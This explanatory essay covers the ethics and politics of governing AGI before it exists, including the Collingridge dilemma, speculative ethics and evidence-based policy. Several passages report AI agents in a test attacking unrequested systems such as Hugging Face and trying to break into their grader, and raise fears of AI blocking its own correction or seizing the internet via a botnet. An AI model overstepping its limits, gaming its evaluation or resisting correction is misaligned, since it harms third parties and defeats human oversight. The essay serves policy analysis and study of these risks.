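# Governing AGI Before It Exists: The Ethical and Political Questions

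## What does it mean to govern AGI before it exists?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Governance means the laws, standards, institutions, agreements and company rules that people use to steer a technology. It includes both government action, such as a statute that requires safety tests, and private commitments, such as a company's promise to let outsiders inspect its models.

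Pre-emptive governance means making rules, institutions and agreements for a technology before it exists, or before anyone knows its effects. (The term is unrelated to pre-emption in American law, where federal law overrides state law.) The practice did not begin with AI. In 1967 states agreed by treaty that none of them could claim the Moon, two years before anyone stood on it. Those states knew what the Moon was, whereas people who make rules for AGI disagree about what it is, when it will come and what it will do. Their rules also have drawbacks in the meantime. When a company holds back a model to test it for dangerous abilities, people go without whatever good the model would have done.

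### Is it still "before"?

The leading AI systems of December 2026 are agents that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, sometimes in large groups. They also help build their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that the most capable AI systems had become strategically important to nations. His main evidence was the cybersecurity skill of one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

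Some people conclude that AGI has already arrived. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that in September US President Donald Trump used an even stronger term, praising AI as "superintelligence" while rejecting efforts to control it. His remark shows how loosely people in power use these terms, but it is weak evidence of what the systems can do, because he was praising an industry rather than applying a definition.

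Much of the disagreement comes from the definition. "Most intellectual work" could mean most questions someone could ask a person at a desk, or most jobs, including their year-long projects and unwritten rules. "As well as people" could mean as well as an average adult or as well as a specialist. A system may meet the definition on the easier readings and fail it on the harder ones, and no experiment will show which reading is correct. Whoever chooses the reading also gains some power over when the rules start to apply.

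This dispute matters less for pre-emptive governance than one might expect. Someone who thinks that AGI arrived this year still faces a technology whose effects on work, war and politics have mostly yet to appear, and most people who use "superintelligence" in the sense given above think that it lies ahead. The dispute becomes a serious problem when lawmakers base a statute on a single definition, because a rule written early may regulate the wrong thing. An analysis in Lawfare warned that the definitions of AI in American state and federal bills may not capture future models, which could differ a great deal in capability and reliability.

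### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described how this difficulty applies to technologies in general in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He saw two problems. The information problem is that people cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is extensively developed and widely used. The power problem is that, by then, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

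The motor car shows how a technology can be hard to govern both early and late. In Britain in the 1900s, one of the main complaints about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The technology would have been easy to redirect then, because there were few cars and no motorways, but nobody knew which harms to avoid. Decades later the deaths, fumes and congestion were plain to everyone, but by then people had put their homes, shops and workplaces at distances that only a car could comfortably cover.

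So a regulator who waits to learn more about a technology tends to lose control over it. There are exceptions, since governments did eventually get lead out of petrol, long after the whole world had come to run on it, and early guesses about harm sometimes turn out to be right. Collingridge recommended a kind of intelligent trial and error, which meant moving in small steps, keeping designs flexible and decisions decentralised, and making sure that people learn quickly from mistakes that do little harm. He did not conclude that regulators should forecast harder, or that inventors should have to prove their inventions harmless.

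That advice may not work for AGI, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. Those who worry most about AGI fear an error that people could neither survive nor correct. The power problem may also take a new form. Cars became hard to control because people came to depend on them. AI could become hard to control for the same reason, but a sufficiently capable system might also act to prevent people from correcting it.

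The speed of AI development makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a timeline from a regional information centre of the United Nations (UN), includes a June 2026 warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the technology was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The warning covers both halves of the dilemma, knowledge and control. Collingridge's regulator at least learned something by waiting. If developers replace each AI system before researchers have finished studying it, regulators who wait may lose control and learn rather little.

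Writers on technology policy use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law to fall behind invention. In 2026, "pacing" came to mean a proposed remedy, which is to slow gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

### Earlier attempts to look ahead

Governments have tried to ease the dilemma for about sixty years. Technology assessment, the organised study of what a new technology might do to society, began in the United States in the 1960s with subjects such as supersonic aircraft, pollution and genetic screening. Congress opened an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995; several European parliaments set up their own offices. At first, experts wrote reports for legislators. Later versions included lay people through consensus conferences and scenario workshops. Dutch researchers developed "constructive" assessment, which gives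 designers the findings while they can still change the design. Critics complained that the results tended to reflect the values of the strongest parties, who were often the technology's developers. Another approach, anticipatory governance, took shape in the 2000s, partly in work on nanotechnology. Its practitioners sketch several possible futures instead of seeking a single correct forecast, connect that work to policymaking, watch what happens and revise. Finland's parliament has a standing Committee for the Future for this sort of work.

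These practices are respectable precedents for pre-emptive governance, but they do little to guarantee that it will work. Americans who wrote new economic rules after the Great Depression had a catastrophe to study, and the crash of 2008 still happened. People planning for AGI have no past case to learn from. According to UNRIC, Secretary-General António Guterres first raised the dangers of AI at the UN General Assembly in 2017. An advisory body called for global governance in 2023, and member states gave a mandate for it in 2024. The institutions were still at an early stage when events overtook them in the summer of 2026.

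### The pacing proposal of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident during a test conducted by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded their performance.

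The economic damage was minimal, as Amodei acknowledged. His fear was of a later group of agents with the same faulty aims and greater ability. Within six to twelve months, he thought, such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
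2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense means that companies take the time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have. It does not require companies to stop training new models.

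Amodei's case for acting in 2026 is, in effect, a claim about where AI stands in the Collingridge dilemma. Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023, but he thinks it made little sense then because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was, he says, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn about dangerous AI from current models, and companies can still slow down. He believes an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk.

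If he is right, people now know enough to act and still have time to do so. This is hard to confirm, because a regulator who still has time and one who has already missed the chance might see much the same evidence. A supporter of the 2023 pause could also reply that it takes years to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties, and that most of that work never depended on having powerful models to study.

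The proposal found support within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that the details needed work. Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government, and said that otherwise the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators. Amodei conceded that, because of China, democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead.

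World leaders took up the theme at the UN later that month. On 21 September, 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". This wording ties action to what systems can do, so states would not have to agree on whether AGI has arrived, but someone would still have to choose the thresholds. The next day, Guterres asked the General Assembly for "responsible pacing of AI", according to *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026).

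The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure, according to Borenstein and Peltz. Some campaigners thought the calls did not go far enough. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed pacing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, but demanded licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Altman and Amodei both addressed the Council and promised to slow down where safety required it. Both companies had released new models since the two men first called for pacing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Those releases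 are consistent with pacing as Amodei defined it, which shows how little the word rules out until somebody specifies a number. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and large AI companies made a narrower promise, in a declaration named after Paris, to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

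### Three disputes in one

People who want to slow AGI development disagree with their opponents about at least three things, and evidence that settles one of these disagreements may not settle the others.

One question is what anyone can know in advance. Amodei took an incident that did little damage as evidence that a disaster could happen within a year. A critic can accept every fact about the incident and still doubt the extrapolation, or doubt that anyone can make such forecasts at all.

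Another question is how to weigh what people know or suspect, and it would remain even if everyone accepted Amodei's forecast. He also believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness a few years before doctors could cure it. Guterres, in a 2026 speech published by the United Nations, recalled that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and said that AI "could compress decades of development into years". A slower pace might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also leave people to die of illnesses that a faster one would have cured. No measurement of what AI agents can do will settle how to weigh those outcomes against each other.

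The last question is who decides. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". Kratsios would not leave those decisions to a new global body either. Someone could agree with Amodei about the danger, and that it outweighs the drawbacks of delay, and still deny that he, the American president, or the fifteen members of the Security Council have the right to set the pace for everybody else. Even if the evaluators embedded in an AI company reported everything they found accurately, people would still have to decide who may act on the report.

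## Can ethics say anything reliable about a technology that has not been built?

Most ethical judgement concerns things that people have done or could do now, but anyone who writes about the ethics of AGI has to judge a technology whose workings and effects are still partly guesswork. In the 2000s, long before the UN discussed AGI, philosophers disagreed about whether anyone could respectably judge such a technology. They were debating nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, whose promoters talked of implants that would read thoughts and treatments that would end ageing.

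### When "if" becomes "then"

The best-known attack on this literature came from Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) observed that much of the new "nanoethics" depended on sentences that begin with a merely possible development and end with a problem that demands attention today. His starkest example concerns immortality. If doctors could ever halt ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of killing. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality is already complicit in murder, which leaves out the question of whether the research can work. He found another example in AI, the claim that if machines come to act more and more on their own, then lawmakers must change the criminal code to hold machines responsible.

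Such sentences rely on readers' credulity, and Nordmann thought they also waste ethical concern, which is scarce. Nordmann and Rip (2009) pointed out in *Mind the gap revisited* that ethicists were debating the privacy of thoughts that no device could read. Most of them overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which can help patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter moods and even personalities. Nordmann also argued that people cannot coherently imagine themselves as radically different beings, and so have no basis for calling the change an improvement. This argument applies more to human enhancement than to AGI, because someone who asks whether AGI might take away her job or her vote is judging by interests she already has.

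Nordmann accepted thought experiments as long as nobody mistook them for foresight, and extrapolation when the imagined future was the stated purpose of research already being funded. His model was climate change, where people first made sure the warming was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without asking ethicists to plan for life in a flooded world. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) interprets his criticism as aimed at attempts to assess the specific consequences of a concrete product while the research is still at an early stage, rather than at speculation in general.

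One of Nordmann's examples has aged badly. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that people who picture 2050 without human-level AI are making a big assumption, so they should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann replied that failing to prove something impossible is no reason to take it seriously, and he called the prospect "incredible". Twenty years later, serious people disagree about whether human-level AI already exists. Nordmann may still have been right that Bostrom's argument was bad, since bad reasoning sometimes reaches a true conclusion. His own rule would also have allowed ethicists to take up AGI fairly soon. DeepMind set out to build it in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, so an ethicist who waited for funded research would have started some years after Bostrom and still had a decade to work.

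### Determinism and failed forecasts

People who move from what a technology could do to what it will do often assume technological determinism, the view that a technology's effects on society can be worked out from its properties alone. Seth Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, considers this the most compelling objection to looking ahead, although he defends the practice. Two such predictions proved too simple. Early critics of the internet saw that it could isolate people in echo chambers and inferred that it would, and when language models learned to write fluently, some commentators expected fake content to destroy democratic institutions on its own.

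Lazar puts much of the theory of human extinction by AI in the same class, because some of its proponents think they can predict the outcome without knowing anything about the world in which a superintelligence arrives. That seems a little hasty. We can predict what a large asteroid would do to a city without studying the city's politics, and a superintelligence's surroundings would likewise matter less if it were that much more powerful than everything around it. The dispute should then be about whether it would be that powerful.

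Long-range forecasts have a poor record, whether they predict endless growth or a plateau. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such exponential curves, prefers S-shaped ones that level off. He fitted one to internet use and predicted a plateau at about 72%, but use in the United States has passed 90%. Expert opinion about AI has also swung widely. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the slogans from "AI is impossible" in 1972 to "AI may kill us all" in 2014, and raises the worry that much of the ethics was about an imagined technology.

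Fisher and Severini conclude that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mainly about how history works, which technical expertise cannot settle. But evidence is still relevant. One sceptical argument they report is that AI trained on human behaviour may only reproduce it, in which case the expected compounding self-improvement would not happen. The acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026, with AI systems helping to build their successors, counts heavily against that argument. Even a government that makes no preparations is relying on a forecast, namely that it will have time to react.

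### Hazards in place of forecasts

Lazar begins his defence by asking when looking ahead is worth the trouble. He gives four conditions:

1. Technical progress is rapid.
2. The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be short.
3. The possible outcomes vary widely in how good or bad they are.
4. People have levers with which they can influence those outcomes beforehand.

Lazar thinks AI meets all four, but he calls the claim about the short gap contentious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that frontier research often takes a long time to become products and services, which would leave more time to wait and see. Lazar answers that the companies developing or financing AI also run much of the software that every sector depends on, so they can put a new model in front of billions of people with an update. Google's founders needed about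 five years to bring their search research to hundreds of millions of users, but by 2010 Facebook could bring an advance in click prediction presented at a conference to 700 million users within months. Still, an update does not change how a hospital or a court works. Lazar's examples show that people can be exposed to a new technology suddenly, but not that its effects will be sudden.

He thinks ethicists can do more about AI than about cloning because of these levers. An ethicist could advise on whether to permit cloning but could hardly change how it worked. The makers of an AI agent choose much of how it behaves, and their choices depend on what they expect it to do in the world. Companies control most of these levers, and some also gain politically from talk of powerful AI.

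To look ahead responsibly, Lazar proposes staying within what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI systems and existing social, political and economic structures. A writer who invents the technology has little to constrain her guesses and nothing to intervene in. If she also lets the society vary freely, she has to predict a whole world and then what AI would do to it.

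Within the horizon, Lazar wants ethicists to look for hazards and opportunities instead of asking what will happen. A hazard is a feature of a system that makes a bad outcome more likely, though not certain, in a given setting. An opportunity does the same for a good outcome. His main example is AI agents. Their progress might stall because they are unreliable, or they might match or far exceed a competent computer user, and he does not say which he expects. He observes that an agent extends the power of whoever directs it, and that large platform companies dominate the economy in which people will use agents. He therefore expects agents to tend to concentrate power. He does not conclude that power will end up concentrated, because people can design agents differently or change the rules for companies that offer them.

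Claims about tendencies are more modest than forecasts, but also harder to test. If power disperses, a forecast that it would concentrate was wrong, but someone who spoke only of a tendency can say that other forces outweighed it. A regulator who can afford only one team of inspectors also needs to know how large each hazard is, and a list of tendencies is little help with that.

### Did early warnings reduce algorithmic bias?

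Lazar offers one success as evidence that anticipating harms works. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities. He writes that the harm so far has been less severe than readers of their work might have feared, and he gives the researchers much of the credit.

He is right that modest harm does not prove the warnings were overblown, because successful prevention can look just like a false alarm. But it does not prove that the warnings worked either; otherwise anyone whose prediction failed could claim to have prevented the disaster. Showing that a warning worked requires a comparison, and audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph provide one. In 2017 researchers tested three companies' programs and later published the error rates. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini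 (2019) retested those companies' programs and also tested those of two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos. Overall error at the three companies in the first audit had fallen by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, their new programs made significantly fewer errors on faces other than those of white men. Amazon's program misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

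That is decent evidence that bad publicity made companies fix a fault, though five companies are few and nobody assigned them to the two groups at random. It gives less support to Lazar's larger claim. The auditors tested products already on sale, so they were correcting a new technology, not anticipating a future one. (Lazar allows for this when he says that researchers intervened beforehand "or at least early".) They also measured error rates on a set of photographs, not harms such as wrongful arrests. The improvement was narrow, too. In *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them, and large gaps remained on other tasks. People seem able to reduce a particular harm quickly once they can measure it in a working system, but no such system exists for many of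 the harms that people fear from AGI.

### Is AGI inside the horizon?

Lazar defines "transformative AI" as AI that rapidly changes nearly every sector of society and has capabilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He suggests two tests for whether ethicists can usefully study it: whether it will grow out of systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives. In April 2025 he answered yes to both. He expected the technology to resemble existing models in its architecture, and he thought the world comparatively stable, at least in its broad structures.

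The technical answer has become easier to defend since then. By March 2026, the website of the MINT Lab, which Lazar directs, said that "under some definitions, we already have AGI". His slides *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, written after the Hugging Face attack, describe "behavioural AGI" as very close, with memory and creativity as the main weaknesses. The term refers to what a system can do, regardless of whether it thinks as people do. At least one hazard he named in 2025, that AI might change the balance between cyberattack and defence, has also begun to look real since agents attacked Hugging Face the following year.

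His assumption about society has held up less well. The MINT Lab's website describes the institutions that have preserved liberal democracy as "in freefall". Lazar could reply that states, markets and large technology companies remain recognisable even while democratic institutions decay. But if the institutions that would govern AGI are changing that fast, ethicists cannot assume they will stay the same while the technology changes. Ethicists can speak more reliably about what AGI would do to a software company organised like those of 2026 than about which public bodies could regulate AGI in 2035.

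AGI in the behavioural sense therefore seems to lie within the horizon, though the social side is getting harder to foresee. In his slides, Lazar calls autonomous superintelligence "plausibly beyond current architectures", but advises people not to bet against it. Ethicists can still examine the plans of those who want to build it. Lazar argues that any laboratory aiming at a safe superintelligence should be able to explain how the public would keep meaningful control of it. A company can fail that test today, whatever the technology turns out to be like. The question also satisfies Nordmann's rule, because it concerns a vision that already attracts money.

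### Supposing superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn instead suppose that superintelligence arrives this century and ask how that should change the priorities of people with different political views. They decline to argue that superintelligence is probable, or even plausible.

Let X be the weight someone gives a goal now, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The weight she should give the same goal in those circumstances is f_Y(X). In the simplest case, f_Y adds a fixed positive amount c, so that f_Y(X) = X + c and everyone should care about the goal somewhat more than before. This is called a "vector field" approach. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point, as a wind map does, and here each point is a political outlook. The arrow shows the direction in which someone with that outlook should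 move. The approach does not require deciding which outlook is correct.

Bostrom and colleagues use economic equality as an example, which can be illustrated with invented weights. Suppose that, on a scale of ten, a socialist gives equality a weight of 8 and a free-market liberal gives it 2, because she thinks redistribution is expensive and discourages work. Then suppose machines come to do almost all the work. A larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, and income from capital is less evenly spread than wages. Nobody knows in advance who will gain, so cautious people of any politics have a reason to want insurance. Redistribution also becomes much cheaper. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. In 2017, the same 5% would have paid each person about $530. These changes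 remove most of the liberal's reasons for a low weight, so she might move from 2 to 5 while the socialist moves from 8 to 9. They still disagree, but both give equality more weight than before. Bostrom and colleagues derive their policy aims, including some on sharing the gains, from shifts of this kind.

The arrow depends on why people hold their views as well as how strongly they hold them. Another person might start at 2 because she thinks it wrong to tax honestly acquired wealth at all, so cheaper redistribution gives her no reason to move. Someone who dislikes inequality only because it leaves people poor might care about it less once nobody is poor. Bostrom and colleagues admit that f amounts to "nothing more than a lookup table" if every outlook needs its own arrow, but they think enough common patterns remain. They also exclude shifts that nobody would want everyone to make. For instance,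 superintelligence might give two states stronger reasons to harm each other, but neither would welcome "attack each other more" as a general policy. That exclusion is sensible, but it is a moral judgement, so the method is not entirely neutral.

Ethics is most reliable about an unbuilt technology when it needs the fewest facts about the future. Suppose that some digital minds count as persons, and that people can copy them cheaply. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let people buy political influence by paying for copies. We can see that these options conflict with ordinary democratic principles even if we don't know whether such minds will ever exist.

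### Has Nordmann's objection only moved?

Bostrom and colleagues mostly treat superintelligence as hypothetical, and they invite unconvinced readers to treat the paper as an "intellectual exercise". But soon after declining to argue that superintelligence is plausible, they drop the conditional and write that the transition to it "will pose substantial, even existential, risks". A footnote cites surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060. Fisher and Severini distrust one of these surveys because people who already take AGI seriously are more likely to answer, and because about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run. If anything, events since then have made the dates look cautious. Even so, by citing the surveys, Bostrom and colleagues rely on some evidence of plausibility after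 claiming to need none.

Armin Grunwald, who studies technology assessment, offers a compromise. He argues that speculation about future technologies is legitimate if people are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that it is exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. A short post from the Oxford Martin School makes the similar point that the more a writer must guess about a technology's features, the more she should keep to theory and avoid practical recommendations. By that standard, the puzzle about copied voters is sound theory but a poor reason to rewrite electoral law now.

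Bostrom and colleagues set aside the probability of Y, but anyone who has to act must estimate it. Suppose a government must fix a policy now and cannot change it later. As a rough rule, someone who gives Y a probability of p might use a weight of (1 − p)X + p·f_Y(X). For the liberal in the example, the weight is 2.3 if p is 10% and 3.5 if p is 50%. The conditional reasoning gives her both ends of the range, but she still needs a forecast to choose a weight within it.

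Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by writing conditional rules, in which a duty begins only when stated circumstances occur. The signatories of September's call on frontier AI did something similar when they tied international action to capability thresholds. A legislature can decide what such a rule should require without agreeing on p. Nordmann's objection still applies, however, to the decision to draft the rule at all, because legislators must judge whether drafting it is a better use of their time than dealing with a harm people already suffer.

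## Should rules wait for evidence?

Lawmakers who think AGI is worth their attention still have to decide when rules should take effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes this problem as an "evidence dilemma", which is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

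### The case for waiting

An early rule may address the wrong harm. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. Most observers had not foreseen how many people would take up AI companions, or that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions. A legislature acting on the usual forecasts would have passed a law about election fakes but none about companions.

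Early rules can also lock in categories that later stop making sense. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a law that labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk". Such a law would treat a program that only reads scanned forms the same as one that decides who gets a policy.

Some mistaken rules are hard to undo. In the 1990s, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. But those restrictions had powerful opponents,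 and a rule that suits the largest companies may meet less resistance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes the warning that start-ups find compliance harder to afford than established companies do, and that barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few laboratories. The damage might also go unnoticed, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

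*AI as Normal Technology* mainly argues that regulators have more time than they think. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to use them, and they expect delays at each stage. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Hospitals have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had been relying on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it gave little early warning.

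If AI's effects build up over decades, governments can respond as harms appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which is the capacity to limit damage wherever it comes from. Governments could help schools and hospitals find flaws in their software, for instance, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on publishing models. Early restriction is poor insurance, in their view, because a policy that helps in one future can do harm in another. If an uncontrollable superintelligence is coming, it may be wise to confine the technology to a few closely watched companies. If AI is more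 like electricity, the same policy concentrates power and makes everyone depend on a handful of models with the same weaknesses.

### The case against waiting

Some rules take so long to make that they will come too late if work on them waits for evidence. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, estimated that countries may need "ten, twenty, or more years" to agree and ratify an AGI treaty and set up a system to govern AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT, he noted that some experts expected AGI itself within ten to twenty years. His estimate is a judgement, not a calculation from past treaties, and those vary a lot. States spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and another twelve bringing it into force, but the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals went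 much faster. Even at the low end of Glenn's range, a treaty begun in 2026 would not be finished until 2036.

Deployment can be quick as well. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a free chatbot is not like buying a computer, and that occasional use changes little. That is a fair reply about jobs and productivity but a less reassuring one about attacks, and they concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. On misuse, they argue instead that defenders can keep up if governments invest in them, and they complain that the American government has mostly failed to do so.

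The attack on Hugging Face is more awkward for them. In 2025 they wrote that risks come mainly from deploying AI and not from developing it, which is why they thought the speed of technical progress mattered less. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests. No customer had to adopt anything, so slow diffusion gave no protection. An essay called *AI is not normal technology* makes a more general objection: effects that arrive gradually at first need not go on doing so. (Its author thinks that some of their policy conclusions may be right anyway.)

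Waiting also assumes that people can correct whatever goes wrong in the meantime. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. If testers find a dangerous ability a month later, a new rule can cover only later models.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an asymmetry between preparing too early and preparing too late. If governments start training evaluators and building tests in the 2020s and AI doesn't transform society until 2050, they will have spent money early on skills that are useful anyway. If the transformation comes in the early 2030s and they have done nothing, the consequences could be severe. The paper also includes the objection that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The asymmetry also depends on which measures governments choose.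 Trained inspectors remain useful if AGI arrives late, but a ban imposed twenty years too early would achieve nothing except the loss of twenty years of benefits.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". That year seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani and including Narayanan, called for evidence-based AI policy. They thought risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers made major policy commitments.

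In the best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, and many take money from the companies that regulation would affect. Experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks, however serious.

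Casper and colleagues' best point is that if lawmakers refuse to require disclosure until they have evidence of harm, they may never get the evidence, because much of it is inside companies that have no duty to release it. Companies also have a reason not to create it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a design's dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might find the email.

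Casper and colleagues' comparison with the tobacco industry is weaker. They ask readers to guess who wrote three anonymous pleas for more evidence. The pleas came from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of climate action in 1990 and members of Congress writing about AI in 2024. The passages sound alike, but people who honestly doubt a risk will also ask for more evidence in much the same words. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not refute it.

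Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to introduce process regulation now, because process regulation reduces ignorance. They list 15 process measures, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

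There is now little dispute that governments should seek more evidence. Later in 2025 the same seventeen researchers, with three more, recommended that governments use policy to speed up the production of evidence, through testing before release, public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. This time they listed their company ties. Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies", and Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers still disagree about licences, bans and limits on release, and about who has to prove what before a government imposes them.

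### What would extra time be for?

Amodei gives a separate reason for having waited. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the models of the time. He is right about research that needs capable models, which gains more from a late pause than an early one. Suppose, for illustration, that models become worth studying in mid-2025 and reach a critical level of danger in mid-2028, giving researchers three years to work with them. A six-month pause in 2023 would delay both dates equally, so researchers would still have three years. A six-month pause in 2026 would delay only the second date, giving them three and a half. This ignores improvements in chips during a pause, which might let developers catch up.

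But Amodei also wants the extra time for public deliberation, because he thinks society must have a say in how people use AI. Unlike researchers, legislators and diplomats do not need capable models to do their work, so six extra months in 2023 would have been as useful to them as six extra months in 2026.

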